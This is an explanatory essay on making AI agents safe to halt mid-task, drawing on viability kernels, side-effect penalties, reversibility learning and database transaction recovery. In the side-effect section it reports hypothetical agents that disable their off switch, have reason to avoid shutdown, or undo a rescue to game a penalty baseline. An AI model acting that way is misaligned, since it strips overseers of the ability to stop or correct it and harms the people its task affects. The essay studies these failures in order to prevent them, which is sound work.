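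Drivers can't solve the problem by choosing a different steady speed, because a slower car needs less room to stop but takes longer to cross. With these numbers, the required amber is shortest at about 11 m/s, and even there it is more than 4.6 seconds. A 3-second amber therefore leaves a zone at every speed where the car can neither stop nor cross in time. Someone has to lengthen the amber, but the car's brakes and the driver's skill can stay the same. Similarly, the shop removed its unhaltable stretch by leaving the old database running during the tests, without giving the agent any new abilities.

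*Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals* reports observations at five junctions in three speed zones. They did not support the objection that drivers might get used to a longer amber and treat it as extra green time, which would bring back the danger.

Even a well-timed light leaves a zone where a very slow car can neither stop in time nor clear the junction at its current speed. At 5 m/s and with 4.8 seconds of amber, this zone lies between about 4 m and 9 m from the line. But Liu and colleagues found that a driver below the speed limit who is caught in such a zone can still clear the junction. The driver in this example could accelerate at 2 m/s² after the one-second reaction and cover almost 39 m before the red, when 29 m would be enough. A check that only considers stopping or continuing at the same speed would wrongly mark the zone as unhaltable. The definition requires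 only that some choice of actions works, so a computation that leaves out an action can make the set too small.

### Random events and opponents

The backward computation requires every possible outcome of an action to be in the set, which protects against the worst case. Aubin and colleagues call disturbances that nobody controls "tyches", and distinguish preparing for the worst of them from dealing with them on average.

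Planning for the worst case can require a much longer stopping distance. From 20 m/s, including the one-second delay, the car needs 100 m to stop on a wet road, where it brakes at only 2.5 m/s², and 220 m on ice, where it brakes at 1 m/s². If the road is icy on one day in 200, 100 m is enough with a probability of 99.5%, but a driver who insists on certainty must always leave 220 m. If the brakes could also fail altogether, no distance would be enough and no moving car would be haltable. The definition of a haltable state therefore includes a required probability p.

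With probabilities, the computation gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. This is the highest chance of a successful stop that any action offers, averaged over that action's possible outcomes. A state is haltable if that chance is at least p. The chance has to cover the whole stop routine, because small risks add up. A routine of ten independent steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 90% of the time. Risks also add up during the task itself. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with a 99% chance of keeping it in the haltable set, has only about a 37% chance of staying there throughout.

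Opponents are harder to guard against than chance because they can choose when to act. Suppose a ten-hour job can't be halted safely during one two-minute stretch. A power cut at a random time has a 1 in 300 chance of falling within that stretch, but an attacker who can watch the job and cut the power will hit it every time. Against such an attacker, it is appropriate to require that every outcome be safe, whatever the attacker does after seeing the agent's action.

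An agent can also keep some distance from the edge. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a bonus for keeping their choice of actions varied, while forbidding actions that lead to failure. Few actions are allowed near a cliff, so the bonus is smaller there, and the agents learned to walk further away. They took longer to reach their goal but were less likely to fall when random errors disturbed their actions. This helps when the size of the disturbances isn't known exactly, although the evidence that it works comes from experiments rather than a proof.

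### The cost of computation

The classic method lays a grid over all the possible states and checks every point. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) point out in *VBOC* that the computation and memory this takes grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a car described by its speed and distance has 10,000 grid points. A robot arm with three joints has a position and a speed for each joint, so it has six variables and a trillion points. Software has the same problem even if every variable is a yes or no. Thirty such variables, for example whether each of thirty customers has received an email, allow about a billion combinations.

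One can avoid the grid by testing only particular states. An established method for robot arms picks sample states and has a computer search from each one for a series of movements that brings the arm to rest. If the search succeeds, the state counts as safe. La Rocca and colleagues, who describe this method, assume that an arm can stay within its limits forever only if it can also come to rest, which they consider true of most robot arms. The assumption is false for the spaceship in position 3 and for a walking robot in mid-stride that can stay upright only by taking another step.

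A successful search proves that a stop routine exists, at least in the model, but a failed search may simply have missed one. An agent can safely treat every state without a known stop routine as unhaltable, because if a routine does exist, the agent loses only some freedom.

Testing sample states scales badly because locating the edge of the set takes a great many of them. La Rocca and colleagues instead compute states that lie exactly on the edge. They showed that if an arm strong enough to hold itself up against gravity can stop from a given position and speed, it can also stop from that position at any lower speed in the same direction. So for each position and direction, they only need the highest speed from which the arm can still stop. Their method searches for this speed directly and trains a neural network on the results. In tests with up to six variables, it was more than twice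 as accurate as earlier methods given the same computing time, or reached the same accuracy six times as fast.

### Learning the set from recorded data

Both the grid and the search need equations that predict what each action will do. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) describes a method that learns a viability kernel without these equations, using recordings of a system in operation. Each recording contains a state, an action, the next state and whether something went wrong.

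The method carries out the kernel computation in rounds, using a neural network in each one. The set starts with all states that don't break the limits. In each round, a recorded step counts as a good example if nothing went wrong and the next state is still in the set from the previous round. The network learns to estimate how likely a step from a given state is to be a good example, and the method removes states where this estimate is below 10%. After round k, the remaining states should be those from which the system can stay safe for at least k steps.

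If the network wrongly keeps a state, it can still remove it in a later round, but a wrongly removed state never comes back, and other states that depended on it may be removed too. Wang and Zhang therefore protect from removal every recorded state that was followed by k safe steps, since the recording proves that those steps were possible.

They tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. The system has only three variables, so they could compute the true set on a grid of about 330,000 points and check the method's result against it. They also compared the method with FVI, which needs the car's equations of motion, and FISOR, which learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps.

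| Method | Overlap with the true set | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

Monotone Viability Learning matches the true set best and is about 65 times as fast as FVI. FISOR has the lowest overlap with the true set, but it was the only method that never classed an unsafe state as safe. That mistake can cause a crash, while classing a safe state as unsafe just makes the agent take a detour. Someone who wants to guarantee a safe stop might therefore prefer FISOR.

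Wang and Zhang also ran 17 standard tests with simulated robots and self-driving cars. A simple policy that imitates the best recorded runs proposes each action, and a second pair of networks estimates whether the action leads to a state in the learned set. If the lower of their two estimates is under 0.99, the system compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted penalty. The average penalty for safety violations stayed within the limit on all 17 tests and was 3–4% of the limit overall. A rival method, GSCO, also stayed within the limit on every test but scored lower on the driving tasks, at 0.42 against 0.58. Imitation without the check scored highest on the eight robot tests, but its penalty for violations came close to the limit.

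These are good results for a method that doesn't use the equations, but they are not a guarantee. Wang and Zhang's proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that the network's errors are small enough, and that the recordings contain enough safe actions in each relevant state. The replacement action doesn't have to pass the check itself, so it may lead out of the set. The safety results are averages over 60 runs per test, which can hide a few very bad runs, as Tetteh and Fleming found with other training methods.

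A more basic difficulty for halting is that the car in the first test can't stop. It always moves at the same speed and stays safe by steering forever. To learn haltable states, one would have to start the rounds from the resting states and let the set grow. The recordings would also need to include enough mid-task stops. If nobody stopped the shop's agent while orders were off, one can't learn from its logs how to get out of that state.

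Penalizing failure during training can also teach an agent to stay in the viability kernel without anyone computing the kernel. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can and still perform its task as well as any safe policy can. Any larger penalty also works, so designers don't have to find the exact number. But the proof applies to the best policy in a system without chance events. Real training only approximates this policy, and a very large penalty can make training harder.

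### What a software task lacks

A car's state is known, because instruments measure the two numbers that describe it. An agent whose command has timed out may have to allow for several possible states. In principle, the backward computation can handle this by working with sets of states instead of single states. But thirty yes-or-no facts already allow about a billion states, and about 2 to the power of a billion sets of them, so in practice the agent has to narrow down the possibilities first.

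A car also has known dynamics. Its brakes will work tomorrow much as they do today, and engineers can measure how well they work on ice. The effect of an agent's tool call depends on programs that other companies can change overnight, and on other people who use the same accounts. Heim and colleagues note that safety guarantees are only as good as the models behind them. Knight Capital's engineers could have modelled the half-updated servers and worked backwards through the model without error, but the result would still have been wrong if the model had left out the function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

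Of the missing pieces, a complete list of harms is the hardest to supply. Every method in this section takes the limits as given. If the shop's owner forgets that customers need an email with a new link in order to log in, the computation will class the state before the emails as a resting state, and more computing power won't reveal the error. Even for a car, the list is longer than it looks. A car standing on a railway crossing has a speed of zero and hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because a train could hit it.

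Designers can still use the method on the part of a task they understand well. The shop's owner can see that turning orders off before the new database is ready creates a risk, without modeling the whole internet. A model with only a few states is more useful than a huge one based on guesses if the agent can reliably tell those states apart and someone has tested a stop routine from each of them.

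## Is a state safe to halt in if everything so far can be undone?

A state can be unsafe to halt in even if everything so far can be undone, because reversibility depends on what the agent could do if it kept acting, and a halted agent doesn't act. A driver halfway along a motorway can take the next exit and go home, but can't safely abandon the car in the middle lane. Conversely, a state can be safe to halt in even after an irreversible action. An agent that has just sent an email can't recall it, but its owner can usually switch it off at that point without doing any harm.

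Undoing helps when it can serve as the stop routine, as it does when the shop's agent turns orders back on. The earlier state has to be a resting state that the agent can get back to within the allowed time and the harm limit. Restarting the shop's old database takes too long, so the state after shutting it down is reversible but not haltable. If an agent takes over a moving car, undoing all its actions only gets it back to a moving car, which is not in a resting state.

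### Penalties for side effects

One reason AI researchers study reversibility is to prevent side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task doesn't require. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it not to, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

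r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the distance between the two, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would rule out making an omelette because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

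The simplest measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and let γ be a number slightly below 1. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where the maximum is over all policies. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, falls as the route gets longer, and is 0 if there is no route. The unreachability penalty is

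d = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty reaches its highest value, 1, after any irreversible change, however small. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once it has broken an egg to make an omelette, the penalty gives it no reason to protect the kitchen.

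Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S of possible states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose only two vases matter, and each is either intact or broken. That gives four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Set γ to 1, so that only whether a state can be reached counts, not how long it takes. Breaking one vase then leaves two reachable states, for a relative reachability penalty of 2/4. Breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

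Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. They call this attainable utility. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small test worlds five were enough, because an action such as wedging a crate into a corner interferes with a great many goals at once.

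All these measures depend on the agent's options. A driver in the middle lane of a motorway has nearly the same options as a driver in a car park, so the penalty would treat the two states as close together, even though only the car park is safe to halt in.

### Three baselines

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. The world changes even if the agent does nothing, so an agent judged against the starting state may try to prevent changes that have nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that has to walk past the belt takes the dish off it.

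The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, but this creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The vase was at rest once the agent had taken it off the belt, and undoing the rescue caused the harm.

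The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would have happened if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its latest action. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds. A third test had a box in the agent's way, which it could push into a corner for good or move aside by a slightly longer route. They averaged the results over 20 runs. With relative reachability and γ at 0.99, the agent behaved as follows:

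| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish from the customer | Saves the vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |

Attainable utility gave much the same pattern. Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because the agent can't restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushes the box. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the start whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum throughout.

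### Inaction rollouts

Comparing states one step apart misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Both research groups therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. They run one rollout from the state after the agent's action and another from the baseline, and compare the two.

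Turner and colleagues show how much this matters using an example in which an off switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose one of the goals in the penalty gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ at 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Without rollouts, this goal therefore adds only 1 to the penalty for disabling the switch, before scaling. In a rollout, the agent that does nothing keeps doing nothing and gets switched off, so the difference is about 250.

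The method penalizes gains as well as losses because staying on increases what an agent can achieve, so an agent penalized only for losses can disable its off switch without penalty. The full method passed five tests, including the off-switch test and a version of the vase on the belt. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed both of these.

The rollouts also contain what someone needs to know about halting, because they simulate what would follow if somebody switched the agent off and nobody took over. If I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing, the rollout is the sequence

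s, I(s), I(I(s)), …

The definition of a resting state concerns the same sequence. To test whether s is a resting state, one runs the rollout for the whole period T and checks whether the total harm stays below the limit H. If the rollout is partly random, one repeats it many times and checks that at least a share p of the runs stay below H.

The side-effect penalty uses the rollouts differently, because it keeps only the difference between them. Suppose a penalty for the shop's agent counted dollars lost over the 60-hour weekend, ignoring the few minutes that each step takes:

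| Action | Loss if the agent then does nothing | Loss if it does nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn orders off | $3,600 | $0 | $3,600 |
| Switch the site to the new database | $3,600 | $3,600 | $0 |
| Turn orders back on | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600, or $0 if only losses count |

The second column is enough to decide whether the state after each action is a resting state. With a limit of $100, the states after the first two actions fail and the state after the third passes. The penalty, by contrast, is zero for switching the site, even though this leaves the shop closed, because the shop was already closed. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it is as large for reopening the shop as for closing it.

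This is deliberate. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that the baseline represents what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". Bad default outcomes don't count against the agent because it didn't cause them. That makes sense if the aim is to stop an agent from interfering with what other people are doing. But mid-task, the default outcome is often bad because of what the agent did a few steps earlier.

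*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) comes closer to a test of halting. Its agents build and remove patterns on a grid where cells live and die by simple rules, so a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has left. To score side effects, the benchmark lets the grid run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and compares the average result with a grid on which the agent never acted. This baseline best isolates the harm done by unfinished work. But the benchmark applies it only at the end of a run, and it measures any change to the bystander patterns, good or bad. A test for resting states could stop the agent at every step of the task, let the grid run on each time, and count only the damage.

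### When doing nothing causes a crash

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a baseline should represent safe behaviour, and doing nothing is often unsafe. Inaction is fine for a cleaning robot, but in tasks that need continuous control, such as highway driving, it probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable to this objection because it is based on the agent ceasing to act in the middle of the task. Using inaction from the start of the task as the baseline doesn't always help, since an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

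An unsafe baseline causes two problems. First, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline, so a heavily weighted penalty pushes the agent towards inaction. Wainwright and Eckersley had already warned that such an agent might conclude that the least disruptive thing was to take its hands off the wheel. Second, the agent isn't penalised for smaller harms that a disastrous default would also have caused. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

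Rollouts have a related flaw. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent considering a jump. The rollout simulates the jump followed by inaction, so the agent can't prepare to land, and the penalty treats every jump as a fall. They suggest simulating something other than inaction, such as the agent's current policy.

The simulated fall is useful for judging whether the agent can halt, because the agent will fall if someone presses stop in mid-jump. Replacing the no-ops with the agent's current policy would remove this information, since the simulation would then assume that the agent carries on with its task. A better replacement is a stop routine. For example, if a car is doing 20 m/s, 40 m from a wall, a rollout of no-ops ends with the car hitting the wall, which correctly shows that it isn't in a resting state. A rollout that starts with full braking ends with the car at rest just in front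 of the wall, which shows that its current state is haltable.

Lindner and colleagues also consider using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline. They note that designing one takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they call the general problem open. A stop routine is somewhat easier to design than a complete safe policy, because it only has to work for a few minutes and end at rest.

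### The open door

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing more. It receives this penalty even if it then closes the door. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and the agent walks off without closing it.

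The shop's agent had the same problem when it turned orders off. In both cases the agent passes through a state that is not a resting state, and one action would repair it, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to take that action. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

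This also brings back the problem of the agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent the offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent with rewards still to come has a reason to avoid being shut down. They propose that the agent should undo effects that were a means to the task, such as the open door, but preserve the task's consequences, such as the intact vase, which are often the reason for doing it. Telling the two apart requires a causal model of the task, and they describe how to use one only for tasks with a definite goal state.

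Later work has narrowed the problem without solving it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats the objection that a sudden interruption can be harmful in any task that needs a sequence of actions. It suggests a compromise in which the agent chooses its actions for a whole window of steps and compares the result with doing nothing for that window. A robot that opens and closes a door within the window isn't penalized, and it has no reason to reverse changes from long ago that other people may have come to rely on. The compromise doesn't help with a stop command that arrives inside the window. A bank transfer that debits one account and credits the other before the window closes is judged harmless, but if the agent is stopped between those two steps, a hundred dollars can be missing from both accounts.

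*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a baseline action. The weight on the penalty rises after harmful outcomes, and above a certain weight the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but the proof assumes that the baseline action never causes harm. They list the choice of baseline action among the method's limitations.

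However, their definition allows the baseline action to differ from state to state, so a designer could use the next action of a stop routine as the baseline. Halfway through the bank transfer, the cautious choice would then be to credit the second account or return the money to the first. If the baseline were to do nothing, the agent would abandon the transfer when it was being most careful.

### Learning what can be undone

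Computing reachability exactly requires a model of the task and a comparison of every pair of states, so several groups have tried to learn it from experience. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed an estimate called precedence, which relies on the order in which states occur. As Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, present it, the precedence of state x over state y is

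ψ(x, y) = E[pairs of moments with x after y] / E[pairs of moments with x and y in either order]

where the expected values are over runs of the agent's policy up to a fixed length. The score for an action is the average of ψ(next state, current state). A score near 1 means that the next state almost always comes after the current one, so the agent seems unable to go back. A score near 0.5 means that the two occur in either order about equally often, so the action is probably reversible. In practice, a neural network learns to guess the order of two states from recorded runs, without any labels from people.

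For example, the shop's orders go from on to off and back to on. The "off" moment comes after one "on" moment and before the other, so turning orders off scores 1/2. The agent deletes the old database and never restores it, so every state without the database comes after the states with it, and deleting it scores 1. These scores are misleading as a guide to halting, because having orders off gets the reassuring score even though the agent can't stay in that state.

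Precedence also depends on what the agent happens to do. Sorstkins and colleagues note that if an agent's behaviour hardly varies, the estimate may label reversible actions as irreversible. For example, an agent that has finished every database move it started has never pointed a site back to the old database, so an estimate based on its records would wrongly label the switch to the new database as irreversible.

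*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for robots that learn by practising alone and sometimes get stuck, for instance by knocking an object off the table. A state counts as reversible if the robot can still reach its usual starting states from there. When PAINT predicts that the robot is stuck, it asks a person to reset the scene and label the states the robot has been through as reversible or not.

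The person only has to check a few states in each run. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once. The person can find the change by binary search, checking the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten checks. In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't leave, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the robot asked for 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps and far fewer than with a version of Grinsztajn's method that could also ask for help.

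The binary search shortcut doesn't work for halting because an agent can get past a stretch where stopping is unsafe, whereas irreversibility lasts until someone intervenes. Suppose a 100-step task can't be safely stopped between steps 20 and 30. A binary search would start at step 50, find that the agent can halt there, and mark all the earlier steps as safe. To find the unsafe stretch, someone would have to check many more states or know where to look.

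PAINT's labels would also mislead anyone who used them to decide when to stop. One of its test robots runs on two legs and can't get up if it flips onto its back. That state is irreversible, but the robot can safely be switched off in it. Running at full speed is labeled reversible, even though the robot may fall over if it loses power. In the maze, the learned classifier erred on the side of caution. It correctly labeled the route to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left.

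Sorstkins and colleagues go further and let the agent take back a bad step. For each action in each state, their system keeps a running estimate Φ of the chance that the agent will return to that state within K steps. It then lowers the reward r according to how unlikely a return is:

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the system also puts the agent back in the state it was in before. They tested this on two standard exercises over 100,000 episodes each. In one, the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it drives a taxi and can try to pick up or drop off passengers in the wrong place.

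| Average per episode | Ordinary learning | With Φ and rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Falls off the cliff | 2.21 | 0.004 |
| Rollbacks on the cliff | – | 3.4 |
| Illegal pick-ups and drop-offs | 110 | 0.07 |
| Rollbacks in the taxi | – | 112 |

All of the improvement came from rollback. With only the reversibility penalty, the agent fell 2.38 times per episode, slightly more often than with ordinary learning, and it also did slightly worse than ordinary learning on the taxi exercise. With only rollback, it scored slightly better on both exercises than with the complete system. The taxi agent needed about as many rollbacks as the ordinary agent made illegal moves, which suggests that it kept attempting illegal moves and the simulator kept undoing them.

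Outside a simulator, it may be impossible to restore an earlier state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on restoring the previous state and that this is harder in real systems. Even when the previous state can be restored, it may be unsafe to halt there. If an agent has debited one account and credited the other, undoing only the credit leaves the hundred dollars missing again. The rollback has to continue until it reaches a resting state, as it does when a database cancels an unfinished transaction, and something other than the halted agent has to be able to carry it out.

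## How do databases make half-finished work safe to abandon?

Database engineers worked out in the 1970s how much a rollback has to undo, and how to carry it out when the program that started the job is no longer running. They group actions into transactions, in which either all the actions take effect or none do. A transaction commits when its actions take effect and aborts when the database removes them. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) traces the idea to contract law, where the parties may negotiate for weeks and any of them can walk away until signing binds them all at once.

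### Gray's three kinds of action

Gray sorts the actions in a transaction by what the database has to do about them if the transaction aborts:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as changing a balance in a database, are ones that the database can undo and has to undo.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash or moving part of an aeroplane's wing, are ones that nobody can undo.

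Actions that affect the outside world must wait until the transaction commits. When a customer asks a cash machine for $100, the database records that the machine should pay out $100, and the machine pays only after the commit. If the customer cancels before then, the database discards the record and no cash has left the machine. Each record carries a number, so if a crash interrupts the payout and the system retries, it can detect and discard duplicates.

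Gray's rule changes only the timing of an irreversible action, whereas the side-effect penalties that AI researchers use discourage the action itself. If an agent has to check the stock, reserve an item and email the customer, it can send the email last. It will then have done nothing irreversible if it stops at any earlier point.

### A transfer that crashes halfway

Suppose the computer crashes during the earlier bank transfer, after the program has debited $100 from the $500 account but before it has credited the empty one. To undo the debit, the database needs a copy of the old balance that survives the crash, so it keeps a log on disk. Each log record contains the transaction's identifier, the item it changed, and the item's old and new values.

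The database must write the log record to disk before it writes the changed balance, a rule called write-ahead logging. Otherwise, the power could fail when the disk holds a balance of $400 and no record of the earlier $500, and nobody could tell that $100 was missing.

Gray, McJones and colleagues, in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, describe how an experimental IBM database used such a log. A transaction committed at the instant its commit record reached the disk. After a crash, the restart program read the log and sorted the transactions into "winners", which had a commit record, and "losers", which didn't. It undid the losers and redid the winners. For the transfer, that works out as follows:

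| Moment of the crash | What the log on disk holds | What restart does | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the debit, before the credit | First account: $500 → $400 | Undoes the debit | $500 and $0 |
| After the credit, before the commit record | First account: $500 → $400; second account: $0 → $100 | Undoes the debit and the credit | $500 and $0 |
| After the commit record | Both changes and the commit record | Redoes any change that hadn't reached the database on disk | $400 and $100 |

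Redoing is necessary because a database keeps recent changes in memory before copying them to disk. After the database writes the commit record, the disk may still show $500 in the first account, but the log contains everything needed to complete the transfer on restart. In every row the balances add up to $500 again, and the program that began the transfer takes no part in the recovery.

The computer can crash during recovery, so Gray requires every undo and redo operation to be safe to repeat. Setting a balance back to $500 is safe to repeat, but adding $100 twice leaves the balance wrong. Usually the item carries a version number, and the operation does nothing if the number shows that the change is already in place. *ARIES*, by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, describes a later method that also logs each step of the rollback, so that a recovery restarted after a crash doesn't undo the same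 change again.

ARIES first redoes all the missing changes, including those of the losers, and only then rolls the losers back. The rollback therefore starts from the state the database was in when it crashed, rather than from whatever mixture of old and new values was on the disk. An agent's stop routine also needs to start from the right state.

Gray and colleagues report that about 97% of transactions in the IBM system succeeded, and that almost all the others failed because a user had entered something wrong or had cancelled. At one transaction per second, the database undid a transaction about twice a minute, while the whole system crashed only every few days. The undo program was therefore in constant use, which also tested it. A stop routine that an agent runs once a year gets no such testing, which is a reason to use the same routine for stop commands, errors and crashes.

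### Why nobody notices the missing $100

The state with $100 missing still exists, in memory or even on the disk. It is harmless because no other program can read it or rely on it.

Suppose a second program could read the first account mid-transfer. It finds $400 and rejects a rent payment of $450. The transfer then aborts and the balance returns to $500, so the rejection was a mistake, but the landlord has already received it. More generally, Gray argues that undoing one transaction would mean undoing every other transaction that had read its results, and some of those may already have committed. A database therefore locks whatever a transaction changes, and other programs have to wait until that transaction commits or aborts.

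An agent can therefore halt safely partway through a transaction, because the database can undo the unfinished work. In the IBM system, aborting a transaction took milliseconds and restarting after a crash took seconds. The database also undid a transaction if the user disconnected unexpectedly, and switching off an agent would cause the same kind of disconnection.

The agent can't safely stay in this state indefinitely, though. If it freezes but stays connected, the lock remains, and the rent payment and anything else that needs that account have to wait. The lock prevents a wrong balance, but the delay does more harm the longer it lasts. The database therefore needs a time limit after which it automatically aborts the transaction.

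### When several databases have to agree

If the two accounts are at different banks, no single log record can commit the transfer. The usual solution is two-phase commit. In the first phase, a program called the coordinator asks each bank to vote yes or no on whether it is ready to commit. In the second, the coordinator tells both banks to commit if both voted yes, and to abort otherwise. Gray compares this to a wedding. Either partner can back out until they say "I do", but afterwards neither can back out alone, and they wait for the minister to pronounce the result.

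Now suppose the receiving bank votes yes, but the coordinator and the paying bank both crash before the receiving bank learns the result. If it commits, it may credit $100 that the paying bank never debited, because the paying bank may have voted no. If it aborts, the $100 may be lost, because the coordinator may have told the paying bank to commit just before crashing. Neither choice is safe, so the receiving bank has to wait with the account locked until one of the others recovers.

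The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, describes the same state. Once a transaction is prepared in this way, it can only be committed or rolled back. The developers intend transactions to stay in this state only very briefly. According to the manual, a prepared transaction keeps its locks, and leaving it prepared for a long time could in extreme cases cause the whole database to shut down.

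If an agent is coordinating several services and somebody switches it off after they vote but before it announces the result, every service that voted yes is stuck. A separate program that keeps running after the agent stops is a better coordinator.

### Skeen's theorem

Dale Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out exactly when this kind of waiting is avoidable. Each participating database is a site, and each site passes through a few states, such as "hasn't voted", "voted yes" and "committed". Consider a site that is the only one still running, so that it has to decide from its own state:

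- It can safely abort if no other site could have committed by then.
- It can safely commit if its own state implies that every site voted yes, and no other site could have aborted by then.

A protocol is nonblocking if a working site never has to wait for a crashed one to recover. According to the theorem, this is true if and only if the protocol meets two conditions at every site. First, the site has no state in which a commit and an abort at other sites are both possible. Second, it has no state in which another site may have committed but it can't yet infer that everyone voted yes.

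In two-phase commit, the "voted yes" state breaks both conditions. Skeen adds a state, "prepared to commit", between voting yes and committing. Once every site has voted yes, the coordinator tells the sites to prepare, waits for all of them to confirm, and only then tells them to commit. If a site has voted yes but has not been told to prepare, no other site can have committed, so the site can abort. If it has prepared, every site must have voted yes and none can have aborted, so it can commit.

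When several sites survive a crash, they elect a new coordinator. The new coordinator first moves all the survivors into its own state, then sends them the decision that fits that state. If it also crashes, its successor will reach the same decision. A crashed site that recovers queries the others for the outcome.

The remedy requires an extra round of messages, which Skeen calls a substantial overhead. The extra round gives every participant a way out without adding new abilities.

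The theorem assumes that messages between working sites always get through and that a working site can reliably find out that another has crashed. Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, drop the first assumption and prove that no protocol is nonblocking if the network can split in two and lose the messages in transit.

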